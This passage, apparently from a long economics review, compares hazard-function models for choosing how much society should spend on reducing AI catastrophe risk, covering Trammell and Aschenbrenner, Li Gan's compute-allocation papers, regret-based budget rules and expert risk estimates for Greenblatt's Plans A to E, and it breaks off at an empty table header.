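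Under constant elasticity, the general formula for the rate at which the hazard falls is g · (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1), where g is the growth rate. With redundant safeguards, the rate is g · (γ − 1), whatever the value of b. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the hazard always falls faster with redundant safeguards. Because each safeguard multiplies the hazard by a fixed fraction, society can make itself safer at less cost, and it takes part of the gain as extra consumption and part as extra safety.

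With the simulation's parameters, the hazard halves about every 173 years on the first curve and every 69 years with redundant safeguards. If β is 86.7, however, the hazard falls at nearly the same rate on the constant-elasticity curve as with redundant safeguards. The share of potential consumption that society keeps falls exponentially on one curve and like 1/t on the other, but even this difference takes very long to appear. If both curves fit the estimate, the calculation used above implies that a society starting today would still keep about 70% after a thousand years on either one. The value of β therefore affects the long-run path more than the choice between these two formulas does.

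### An infinite slope at zero spending

The simplest version of the model has an awkward implication. The hazard rises only while society spends nothing at all on safety and begins to fall as soon as it spends anything. Over the past century, the hazard has arguably risen while safety spending has risen too. To allow for this, the appendix multiplies the first hazard function by

(1 − (1 − x)^ε)/x,

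with ε between one half and one. The slope is now infinite at zero spending, so the first dollar is always worth spending as long as the future has any value. Society's sacrifice grows smoothly from the start, and the hazard rises for a while before it turns down.

In the paper's example, ε is 0.6 and β is 2. Spending the first 0.1% of consumption then removes 1.7% of the hazard, compared with 0.2% on the unmodified curve, and spending 5% leaves 79% of the hazard instead of 90%. Although the slope is infinite at zero spending, the elasticity with respect to spending is only about 0.01 at a budget of 0.1%, the value that Jones treats as a lower bound. Near zero spending, the elasticity rises roughly as the 0.6th power of the budget, so this curve falls between the power law and the exponential, with a ζ of about 0.6.

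A lower ε makes small sacrifices more effective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if early sacrifices reduce the hazard too much, the hazard falls even in the early period instead of rising first. At an ε of 1, the extra factor disappears, leaving the unmodified curve. As the consumption that is kept approaches zero, the extra factor approaches ε, which lowers the hazard by a constant proportion but doesn't change any of the long-run rates.

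### Conclusions that need no formula

The appendix also covers which results hold without a particular hazard function. It keeps the same utility function, with γ above 1, and assumes that technology grows without limit. The hazard can be any smooth function of technology and the consumption left after safety spending, provided it meets three conditions. Safety spending must not have increasing returns, the hazard must fall to zero as consumption does, and advances in technology must not raise the hazard when consumption is held constant.

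Under these conditions, the hazard falls towards zero whenever optimal consumption keeps growing. Because the hazard is zero when consumption is zero, and returns don't increase, giving up one percent of consumption lowers the hazard by at least about one percent. At the optimum, the hazard therefore can't exceed C^(1−γ)/V, which approaches zero as consumption grows.

Long-run survival requires more than a falling hazard, because a hazard that falls too slowly still makes catastrophe certain eventually. It is enough for consumption to grow at least slightly faster than time raised to the power 1/(γ − 1), which is time squared when γ is 1.5. Steady exponential growth easily meets this condition. But under some hazard functions, the planner holds consumption back. If the hazard is A · x, for example, freezing consumption only keeps the hazard constant, and the chance of long-run survival is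 zero however fast technology grows.

If policy is optimal, permanently speeding up the whole path of technology never lowers the chance of survival. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which policy follows a fixed schedule regardless of technology. Faster growth can then reduce a positive chance of survival to zero.

These theorems do not determine when safety spending should start, how large it should be or how much risk it should leave, all of which depend on the curve at small sacrifices. They also do not cover several of the curves in the earlier sections. The logistic curve in spending violates the condition on returns. Any permanent floor on the hazard violates the condition that the hazard can fall to zero, and makes catastrophe certain over unlimited time.

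The same reason rules out a power law in the share of consumption spent on safety. The power law fitted to Shulman and Thornley's estimate would leave about 63% of the hazard even if society spent all its consumption on safety, so civilisation could survive in the long run only if new technology itself made the world safer.

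## Gan: refitting several hazard models to one judgement

In four papers from October and November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, fits a model of AI risk to the judgement that a year's pause in development would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This change in risk is much larger than the tenth of a percentage point in Shulman and Thornley's estimate. Some of the policies in Gan's papers fall inside the range the judgement covers, while others go far beyond it.

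### Knowledge, time and two kinds of hazard

The model follows one AI developer through a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can do all of the developer's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The developer gives 50% of its computing power, or compute, to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

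*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets out the hazard rate most clearly:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S).

F is the level of capability, F′ is its monthly rate of increase, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, state hazard, is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and it accrues every month. The second, step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger model, and it accrues with each gain in capability. A developer that slows down without learning anything adds months of state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged.

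Knowledge lowers both kinds of hazard exponentially and grows every month by σ · y(s), where s is now the share of compute given to safety research. The yield σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5% share, and y(s) adjusts it for other shares:

y(s) = ½ + ½ · √(s/0.05).

Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the developer crosses in the last three months.

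### From a pause to a yield

Both probabilities come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes ways to regulate American AI companies and gives the figures "for the sake of example". Gan notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also gives 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. In the original, the 40% is the risk under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan instead reads it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research keeps its 5% share and compute stops growing.

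In cumulative hazard, this is a fall from 1.386 to 0.511. Twelve more months of learning multiply all the later hazard by e^(−12σ), while the pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The yield must therefore satisfy

1.386 · e^(−12σ) + 0.018 = 0.511,

which gives a σ of 0.0861. Each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year of it leaves 36%. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same yield to the leading country in a contest between two and simply assumes that its rival learns half as fast.

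The pause gives the developer more time for safety research but leaves the share of compute unchanged. The judgement therefore fixes σ but provides no information about y(s), the effect of extra compute. In an illustrative calculation, the developer raises its safety share from 5% to 14.8% and keeps capability research at 50%. Gan's formula, which assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, then gives a risk of 58%. The risk would be 72% if nine tenths of that learning needed no dedicated compute, and 42% if all of it needed compute. All three versions fit the judgement about the pause exactly.

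The square root also makes hazard exponential in knowledge but not in compute, which gives the intermediate curve (ζ = 0.5) from the comparison of exponential and power-law curves. At a given capability and date, quadrupling the safety share doubles the elasticity of the hazard. At the usual 5% safety share, the formulas imply that 1% more safety compute lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.16%. At a 14.8% share, the elasticity is about 0.36.

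### Who should give up compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they receive during the takeoff, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research no longer needs its compute.

In the main comparison, a regulator may deprive customers of no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the shares stay constant, this limit allows a safety share of 14.8%, which lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. Customers lose less when compute is taken from them early, because there is less of it and the models are worse, and knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the hazard still to come. If the risk at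 full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best policy that takes compute from customers lowers it to 14%.

Gan measures how much service customers lose when compute moves into safety from each source, starting from the 14.8% allocation. Moving one unit of compute share from customers loses them 39.3 units of service. Moving one unit from capability research loses them 66.1 if they can use all the compute that research releases at the end of the takeoff, and 37.1 if they can use none of it. For the same reduction in hazard, customers therefore lose less service when the compute comes from capability research only if each unit moved from there removes more than 1.68 times as much hazard as a unit moved from customers in the first case, or more than 0.94 times as much in the second.

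The model gives a ratio of 1.25, because a slower takeoff leaves more time for knowledge to accumulate. The safety budget should come from customers' compute if customers can use all the released compute, and from capability research if they can use none. Customers' share of compute after the takeoff is 95% in the first case and 45% in the second, and the answer changes at 63.5%.

### What the robustness tables vary

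Gan then changes the assumptions about hazard one at a time, each time refitting the yield to the pause and rebuilding h and k so that full speed still gives the chosen probability. The next table shows the results for the best customer-funded policy.

| Variation | Fitted yield | Risk under the policy | Break-even customer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.086 | 51.0% | 63.5% |
| State hazard is 25% of the total | 0.085 | 51.4% | 65.3% |
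| State hazard is 75% of the total | 0.088 | 50.6% | 61.8% |
| Half the hazard in the upper half of the capability range | 0.094 | 51.0% | 63.2% |
| 90% of the hazard in the upper half | 0.084 | 50.9% | 63.6% |
| A pause lowers risk to 30% | 0.117 | 43.2% | 64.5% |
| A pause lowers risk to 50% | 0.060 | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Full-speed risk of 25% | 0.086 | 13.8% | 63.5% |
| Full-speed risk of 90% | 0.086 | 69.4% | 63.5% |
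| 36-month takeoff | 0.084 | 25.4% | 60.9% |

Changing the judgement about the pause moves the predicted risk by 15 percentage points but the break-even share by only 2.5. A takeoff twice as long halves the risk, because safety researchers have twice as long to work before the most dangerous models arrive, but it lowers the break-even share by less than three points. People could therefore agree on who should pay for safety even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

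The ratio has to stay at 1.25 in the rows with a different full-speed risk. When Gan lowers that risk to 25%, the risk after a pause falls to 10%, which keeps the proportional cut in cumulative hazard the same. The yield therefore stays at 0.086, and every hazard shrinks by the same factor.

Refitting the yield also keeps safety research productive in every row. When Gan instead cuts the yield to a tenth and leaves the hazard functions unchanged, slowing capability research removes less hazard than taking compute from customers. The break-even share drops to 38%, so the compute should come from customers even if they cannot use the released compute. This reversal occurs once the yield is below about 14% of its fitted value.

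Assumptions about compute matter much more than the variations in the table. If capability research at full speed takes more than 64% of compute, a small cut causes little delay, and research should give up compute regardless of how much customers can use. If it takes less than 42%, customers should always give up the compute instead. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, which would put the company above the 64% threshold. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.

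The break-even share also depends on the returns to safety compute. Replacing the square root in y(s) with a power of 0.2 raises the share to 95%. This changes the shape of the curve relating risk to spending, and the change is enough to put the answer in doubt.

### Comparisons that refitting can change

The effect of a ceiling on the monthly hazard is less stable, because its direction depends on what Gan holds fixed when the yield of safety research changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests a ceiling of about 5% a month, which the developer meets by slowing down, in a case where safety research is half as productive as the fitted yield implies. If Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still gives a 75% risk, the ceiling raises the risk to 82%. If Gan leaves the hazards as they were, full speed gives a 94% risk and the ceiling lowers it to 88%.

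The paper also compares policies across ten versions of the safety technology, adjusting each policy so that it delays development by at most a year. Minimum compute shares for safety and customers lower the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point reduction.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan sets the strength of competition so that three racing companies each choose to put half their compute into capability research. No strength of competition produces this choice if a pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The row above in which a pause lowers risk to 50% can therefore be used for the question of who pays, but not for the model of the race.

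### Trying another form

These variants differ in how fast knowledge grows, how well it carries over to stronger models and where the hazard falls. They all keep the factor e^(−S), so each extra unit of knowledge always removes the same fraction of the hazard. The tables therefore do not test the exponential form itself.

To test the exponential curve, an economist would replace e^(−S) with another function, refit that function to the pause, rebuild the hazards to give 75% at full speed, and solve for the best policies again. This requires more information than Gan's version. On an exponential curve, a developer's knowledge before the takeoff doesn't change the proportional effect of further learning, so Gan can set it to zero. A power law requires an estimate of that initial knowledge, and a curve with a floor requires an estimate of the floor's height.

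The next table shows part of such a test. Its alternatives to the exponential are illustrative calculations that do not appear in Gan's papers. Every curve gives 75% at full speed and 40% after a pause. The middle columns hold the safety share at 14.8% instead of solving for a new optimum. The last column is for the most ambitious policy in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, in which the developer puts all its compute into safety for a year, then resumes development at the normal pace and puts all its spare compute into safety.

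| Effect of knowledge on hazard | Risk with a 14.8% safety share | Hazard removed by research funding, relative to customer funding | Risk under the most ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 58% | 1.25 | 2% |
| Exponential, with a floor at 20% of full-speed hazard | 55% | 1.25 | 25% |
| Power law, starting with 12 months' worth of knowledge | 57% | 1.25 | 6% |
| No effect until 28 months' worth of knowledge, then no hazard | 75% | Research funding adds hazard | 2% |

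The first three curves all give a safety share of 14.8% because the effect of that share is within the range the judgement covers. By the end of the takeoff, the larger share has added the equivalent of about 6.5 months of ordinary safety research, and all three curves match the judged effect of 12 months.

They all give the ratio of 1.25 for a different reason. Both sources of compute lower risk mainly by adding knowledge, so a change in how much protection knowledge gives affects both about equally. At this allocation, the ratio stays below 1.47 for any curve where more knowledge never raises the hazard. The ratio would have to reach 1.68 for capability research to be the cheaper source, so customers remain cheaper if they can use all the released compute.

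The other half of Gan's answer fails under the threshold curve. With a 14.8% safety share, the developer accumulates only about 24.5 months' worth of knowledge by the end of the takeoff, short of the 28 it needs. Moving a little more compute from customers to safety achieves nothing. Taking it from capability research makes things worse, because the developer spends longer with dangerous models and still does not reach the threshold. Funding safety from capability research is then the wrong choice even if customers cannot use the released compute.

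The smooth curves differ widely for the most ambitious policy, which adds the equivalent of about 61 months of research, five times the change that the judgement covers. With a floor at 20% of full-speed hazard, the state hazard of the final model cannot fall below about 12% a month, more than twice Gan's ceiling. On the exponential curve, a regulator can guarantee that the hazard stays within that ceiling with at most a year's delay, if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted yield implies. With any floor above about 8% of full-speed hazard, no level of productivity would be enough.

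## The cost of choosing the budget from the wrong curve

Several curves have the same risk and elasticity at today's spending, but their optimal budgets range from 0.066% to 1.12% of consumption. A planner who has to commit to one budget may well take it from the wrong curve. The budget's regret is the welfare lost by choosing the best budget for one curve when another is true.

The simple planner's loss is s + v · r(s), so regret is the loss at the chosen budget minus the smallest possible loss on the true curve. The next table uses the earlier benchmark, with spending of 0.01% of consumption, a risk of 1%, an elasticity of 0.1 and v = 18. The floor is 0.556%, half the risk at zero spending, and the logistic in spending starts at 95% of its ceiling. All figures in the table are percentages of a year's consumption. They and the other unsourced calculations below are illustrative and do not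 come from a published study.

| Budget chosen | Power law true | Exponential true | Exponential with a floor true | Logistic true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12% (best for the power law) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| 0.53% (best for the exponential) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.24% (best for the exponential with a floor) | 0.99 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.066% (best for the logistic) | 2.62 | 9.73 | 2.05 | 0 |
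| 0.01% (today's spending) | 5.66 | 17.38 | 7.72 | 17.94 |

At today's spending, the total loss is about 18% of consumption on every curve. Any of the other four budgets would lower it, whichever curve is true.

### Why a wrong budget can cost little

If the power law is true but the planner chooses the budget that is optimal for the exponential, society underspends by 0.593% of consumption, and the remaining risk is 0.67% instead of 0.62%. The extra risk costs 0.877% of consumption, so after subtracting the savings, the net loss is about 0.28% of consumption, or $54 billion a year for the United States.

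That is a large sum, but it is small compared with the gap between the power-law planner's expected loss from catastrophe, 11.2% of consumption a year, and the exponential planner's, 0.1%. Most of this gap would remain if the planners swapped budgets, because no budget can bring the total loss below 12.3% under the power law, while either budget removes nearly all the risk under the exponential.

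Errors close to the optimum cost even less, because an extra dollar spent there returns about a dollar in benefits. Under the power law, spending 20% too much or too little costs less than 0.03% of consumption. *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) describes the same pattern in production planning, where even large departures from the optimum often change the payoff little. But the bottom two rows of the table show that this pattern has limits.

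### When underspending is the worse error

Overspending can't cost more than the excess amount spent, as long as extra spending doesn't increase the risk, but underspending can cost more than it saves. If the true risk curve is exponential and the planner chooses the budget that is optimal for the logistic curve, society saves 0.46% of consumption, but more than half the risk remains. The net loss is 9.7% of consumption, about $1.9 trillion a year. The most expensive case of overspending in the table costs 1.05% of consumption.

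Underspending isn't always worse, though. If the choice is only between the exponential's budget and the power law's, wrongly choosing the larger one costs 0.49% of consumption, while wrongly choosing the smaller one costs 0.28%. The difference grows when society already spends a lot. If it already spends 1% of consumption, choosing the exponential's budget of 6.9% when the power law is true costs 2.95% of consumption, and choosing the power law's 1.7% when the exponential is true costs 1.60%.

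The benefit-cost ratio at today's spending, M, explains much of this. In the main benchmark M is 180, so a planner who doesn't add the first dollar gives up $180 worth of safety to save $1. When today's spending is 1% of consumption, M is 1.8, so the planner gives up only $1.80 worth. A high M is therefore a good reason not to stay near today's budget, but it is a poor reason to choose the largest of several budgets that are all far above it.

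### Average the curves, not the budgets

A planner who can give each curve a probability should use those probabilities to average the risk at each level of spending, then find the best budget for the averaged curve. This works because the expected loss is s plus v times the expected risk.

With equal weight on the exponential and the power law, the best budget is about 0.67% of consumption, lower than the 0.83% average of the best budgets for each curve alone. It is lower because, under the exponential, almost no risk is left once spending reaches 0.6% of consumption. Beyond that, another dollar reduces risk appreciably only if the power law is true, which has a probability of one half.

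Averaging the budgets costs only about 0.02% of consumption here, but it can be costly if one of the curves has a threshold. In the earlier example where another dollar of safety spending buys only 72 cents' worth of safety, the best budget is zero under the exponential curve and 7.0% under the logistic. The average, 3.5%, pays for only half the logistic's drop in risk. If the two curves are equally likely, the best budget is 6.4%, and spending 3.5% instead costs 2.2% of consumption a year. The best budget stays at zero until the probability of the logistic reaches about 18%, then jumps to about 5%, so a planner in this position should spend either nothing or at least about 5%.

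Climate economists have found a large gap of the same kind when they average inputs instead of outcomes. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) calculates the damage from an extra tonne of carbon using the time and risk preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries. The average of the individual results was $30.5 a tonne. Averaging the preferences first and running the model once gave $5.4.

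### An exponential with an unknown rate

Averaging can also change the type of curve. Suppose the planner is sure that risk falls exponentially with spending but does not know the rate k. If k follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers with shape a and rate b, the expected fraction of the original risk that remains at spending s is

∫ e^(−ks) · [bᵃ/Γ(a)] · k^(a−1) · e^(−bk) dk,

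where k runs from zero to infinity and Γ is the gamma function. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+s)k), and the integral of k^(a−1) · e^(−(b+s)k) is Γ(a)/(b + s)ᵃ. The result is therefore

(b/(b + s))ᵃ = (1 + s/b)^(−a).

The elasticity of this averaged curve is a · s/(b + s). At small budgets, it grows in proportion to spending, as on an exponential. At large budgets, it levels off at a, so the curve has a power-law tail. ζ, which distinguishes the two standard curves, falls from 1 to 0 as spending rises.

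The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to discount rates, with years in place of spending. For *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001), he asked 2,160 economists what rate they would use to discount the effects of climate policy. Even if each of them believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes the effective rate decline over time. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) explains that the higher rates shrink values in the distant future to almost nothing, so the lower rates come to determine the effective rate. Likewise, at a large safety budget, almost all the expected risk comes from the possibility that k is low, because if k is high, the spending has already removed nearly all the risk.

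Hazard rates over time behave the same way. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* reports a result by Sozou, who averaged the chance of survival over an uncertain hazard rate. For a suitable distribution of hazard rates, the average is 1/(1 + kt), where t is time and k is a constant. This is the formula above with a = 1.

The next table shows how uncertainty about k changes the budget. In every row, the averaged curve has a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.1 at today's spending, which requires b = s₀ · (a/η − 1).

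| Standard deviation of k relative to its mean | Shape a | Optimal budget | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single exponential) | No distribution | 0.53% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.74% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25% | 0.075% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.58% | 0.35% |
| Close to 3.2 (nearly the power law) | Close to 0.1 | 1.12% | 0.62% |

Moderate uncertainty about k more than doubles the budget. When a falls to the elasticity, 0.1, b reaches zero and the averaged curve becomes the benchmark power law. A planner who firmly believes the curve is exponential could therefore have reason to budget as if it were a power law, but only if opinions about k varied very widely. In *Positively gamma discounting*, Freeman and Groom (2014) fitted a gamma distribution with a shape of 2.54 to the positive answers in Weitzman's survey, which makes the standard deviation 63% of the mean. The same relative disagreement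 about k would give a safety budget of about 0.86%.

Freeman and Groom also raise an objection that matters more here than in climate policy. Asking more economists for a discount rate won't shrink the spread of answers if they disagree because their ethics differ. But if they are all forecasting one true number, each independent forecast adds information, and the planner should use the uncertainty about the average forecast, which is much smaller than the spread. With gamma discounting, the 400-year rate is 32% of the short-term rate. It rises to 72% if the survey contains as much information as 12 independent forecasts.

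The effect of safety spending is a matter of fact, so disagreement about k should count as forecasting error. Suppose experts' estimates of k have a standard deviation equal to their mean, as in the third row of the table. With 12 independent and unbiased experts, the uncertainty about their average corresponds to a shape of 12, and the budget falls from 1.25% to 0.60%. But AI safety experts mostly share the same theories and lack of data, so a survey of hundreds might contain far fewer than 12 independent opinions. The experts could also share an error that averaging can't remove.

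Gollier (2016) makes a different criticism in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, arguing that no social preference in the standard expected-utility framework generally supports gamma discounting. His objection concerns a rule for valuing money at different dates, so it does not apply to the safety budget, where the planner averages several estimates of the probability of one event, as expected utility requires.

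### Choosing without probabilities

Some planners will not want to put a probability on each curve. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe the usual approach to such decisions. Decision theorists largely agree on the first step, which is to discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. On the four curves in the regret table, this rules out today's spending, along with every other budget below 0.066% or above 1.12% of consumption.

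The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and there is no single best way to do so. Maximin picks the budget whose worst outcome is least bad, while minimax regret picks the budget whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although the rules agree only in special cases. In the benchmark, they give quite different budgets.

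| Rule | Exponential and power law only | All four curves |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected welfare, with equal weights | 0.67% | 0.49% |
| Minimax regret | 0.72% | 0.46% |
| Maximin | 1.12% | 1.12% |

Whichever of the four curves is true, the minimax-regret budget loses at most 0.39% of consumption compared with the best budget for that curve. The expected-welfare budget loses 0.24% on average, so a planner should be willing to pay up to $46 billion a year to learn the true curve before setting the budget.

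Maximin gives the power law's budget because the power law has the highest loss even at its best budget. Lashkari's ambiguity-averse planner would choose this way. The rule has a serious weakness here because money may hardly help in the worst case. If we add an exponential with a floor at 90% of today's risk, that curve becomes the worst case and the maximin budget drops from 1.12% to 0.062%. One such curve is enough to make the planner spend less, even if every other curve favours spending more. The minimax-regret budget stays at 0.46%.

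Minimax regret has its own weakness in that its choice can depend on options nobody picks, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out. Suppose a legislature caps safety spending at 0.5% of consumption. The cap still allows the 0.46% that the minimax-regret planner would have chosen, but it rules out the best budgets for the power law and the exponential. This reduces the regret from underspending on those curves, so the minimax-regret budget falls to 0.36%. The expected-welfare planner still chooses 0.49%.

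In climate policy, minimising the largest regret leads to much stronger action than averaging across models. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 model structures from published components, found the best policy for each and tested every policy on every structure. The minimax-regret policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that weights all structures equally. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more carbon than is optimal causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high as the largest from emitting too little.

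The two rules nearly agree in the safety benchmark because all four curves have the same stakes and differ only in what spending achieves. Rennels and colleagues attribute most of the lopsided regret in their results to uncertainty about the stakes, especially whether warming permanently slows economic growth, and say they had few alternative models of the cost of cutting emissions. Uncertainty about the stakes has a similar effect in the safety problem. Adding a fifth curve, a power law with today's risk at 10% instead of 1%, raises the expected-welfare budget with equal weights to 2.3% of consumption and the minimax-regret budget to 3.5%.

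### A limit that holds for every curve

One limit on the budget requires no assumption about shape. If a budget s* is optimal, it must be at least as good as today's spending, so

s* + v · r(s*) ≤ s₀ + v · r₀.

Since risk can't be negative, the increase in spending, s* − s₀, can't exceed v · r₀, the value of removing the whole risk. In the benchmark, this limit is 18% of consumption a year.

A curve can come arbitrarily close to this limit if nearly all the risk disappears at a threshold just below it. The limit is much lower if each extra unit of spending removes at most the same fraction of the remaining risk as the unit before. Such curves, called log-convex, include the exponential, the power law, the exponential with a floor and any average of exponentials, but not the logistic in spending.

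To prove the bound, let z be the extra spending at the optimum, and let x be z times the fraction of the remaining risk that one more unit of spending would remove. Earlier units removed at least as large a fraction, so the remaining risk is at most r₀ · e^(−x). At the optimum, the last unit's benefit equals its cost, so z equals v times the remaining risk times x. Therefore z is at most v · r₀ · x · e^(−x). Since x · e^(−x) is never more than 1/e, z is at most v · r₀/e, or about 0.37 · v · r₀.

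This is the 37% rule that Gordon and Loeb found for two families of curves in computer security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending it to many more families, and *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives log-convexity as the condition for the rule to hold. According to Willemson, Hausken found the first exceptions, using logistic and other curves.

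In the benchmark, the tighter upper limit is 6.6% of consumption. Knowing today's elasticity does not reduce it further, because the fraction of risk that each dollar removes could drop sharply just above today's spending and then stay constant. The logistic budget of 7.0% in the threshold example exceeds this limit. A planner who wants to justify extra spending of more than 37% of v · r₀ must therefore argue that, over some range of higher spending, each dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the last.

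### What Growiec and Prettner's figures measure

The largest estimates in this literature measure the value of removing the whole risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to guarantee a prosperous future with advanced AI. The planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment AI takes over, and 93.9% if humanity, having survived the takeover, would face a further 10% chance of extinction fifty years later.

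These figures assume a discount rate of 3%, economic growth of 30% a year after the takeover, and logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. Growiec and Prettner call the choice of logarithmic utility conservative, because with the more realistic utility functions they consider, the planner would either refuse to develop the technology or give up almost everything.

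In Growiec and Prettner's results for an immediate risk p, the share of consumption the planner gives up fits the formula 1 − e^(−20.8p), where 20.8 corresponds to v. A 1% risk gives a sacrifice of about 19% of consumption, compared with 18% in the benchmark, but their planner pays forever and the simple planner pays for only ten years. The simple planner's limit, v · r₀, becomes impossible to pay for large risks, reaching 180% of consumption at a 10% risk. Logarithmic utility keeps the sacrifice below 100% because each further cut in consumption hurts more.

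Of the 20.8, 10 is the growth rate divided by the discount rate. The other 10.8 is the logarithm of today's consumption relative to the level at which life is no better than death, which implies that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. Consumption appears to be measured in dollars, with that minimum level set at one dollar a year. If people consumed a hundred times the minimum, the planner would still give up 77% to avoid the 10% risk, so removing the risk would still be worth a great deal.

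The figure of at least 10% of consumption for Yann LeCun's estimate assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and a 1% chance later. But those probabilities apply only after an AI takeover, which has a probability of 0.5% in their illustration of LeCun's view. The overall risk is then about 0.01%, two hundred times lower than the roughly 2% risk the planner is paying to remove. For an immediate risk of 0.01%, their formula gives about 0.2% of consumption.

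Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, although their calculation has no risk curve. If the simple planner faces a 10% risk, and today's spending and the elasticity match the benchmark, the best budget is about 9.1% of consumption under the power law and 0.76% under the exponential. Both budgets are far above today's spending and far below 87.5%.

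## What evidence could tell the curves apart

To tell the curves apart, researchers would need to know ζ, which measures how fast the elasticity changes as spending grows, and the height of any floor. They can't get either from today's elasticity. Shulman and Thornley's estimate and the pause judgement behind *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* each describe a single change in effort, so neither shows what ζ is or whether there is a floor. The unsourced calculations below are again illustrative.

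### The scale at which the curves separate

The next table shows the risk on each curve if society spends 2, 10 or 100 times the main benchmark of 0.01% of consumption. For the United States, that means about $3.8 billion, $19 billion or $190 billion a year. As in the main benchmark, the risk at the starting level of spending is 1% and the elasticity is 0.1. Both logistic curves start at 95% of their ceiling, and the floor is again 0.556%.

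| Curve | Risk at 2 times | Risk at 10 times | Risk at 100 times | Elasticity at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.93% | 0.79% | 0.63% | 0.10 |
| Exponential | 0.90% | 0.41% | 0.00005% | 1.0 |
| Exponential with a floor | 0.91% | 0.61% | 0.56% | 0.21 |
| Logistic in log spending | 0.87% | 0.17% | 0.002% | 1.7 |
| Logistic in spending | 0.76% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 20 |

At twice today's spending, the risk under the power law is only 3% higher than under the exponential. At ten times today's spending, it is about twice as high, and at a hundred times, it is more than 12,000 times as high.

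We could never tell the curves apart by counting catastrophes. Suppose an observer could watch many copies of the world for a decade each, and accepted a 5% chance of mistaking either curve for the other. To tell the exponential from the power law, they would need about 1.2 million worlds at twice today's spending, 4,200 at ten times today's spending and 470 at a hundred times. Any usable evidence has to come from people's judgements or from outcomes more common than catastrophe.

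Ten times today's spending seems the most useful level at which to look for evidence that distinguishes the curves. A careful estimate might detect the difference between them at that level. The budget would also still be far below the optimum for both the exponential and the power law, so society would not regret spending that much under either curve.

Smaller increases in spending could reveal ζ but probably not a floor. At today's spending, ζ is 0 on the power law, 1 on the exponential and 2.9 on the logistic in spending. On the exponential with a floor it is 0.87, too close to the plain exponential for any realistic measurement to distinguish them. The floor becomes detectable only when the elasticity stops rising, which in the benchmark happens at 5.7 times today's spending, where the elasticity peaks at 0.28.

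### Expert judgements at several levels of effort

The simplest way to learn about ζ is to ask experts to estimate the risk at more than one level of effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) comes close to this by describing five plans that differ in the political will they require and the time they leave for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team with limited computing power inside a company, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort.

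Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Charbel Raphael, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a table with the same risks for those two plans and risks of 13%, 20% and 45% for Plans B, C and D. Weighting each plan's risk by the plan's probability gives an overall risk of 38%.

Lead time can serve as a proxy for spending when fitting curves to these numbers. For Plans B and C, the table below uses the midpoints of the lead-time ranges on a logarithmic scale, which are 21 months and 4.2 months. It leaves out Plan D, which has no stated lead time. The last column uses the curve from the previous section that averages exponentials with different rates.

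| Plan | Lead time | Estimated risk | Exponential through C and A | Power law through C and A | Averaged exponential through E, C and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
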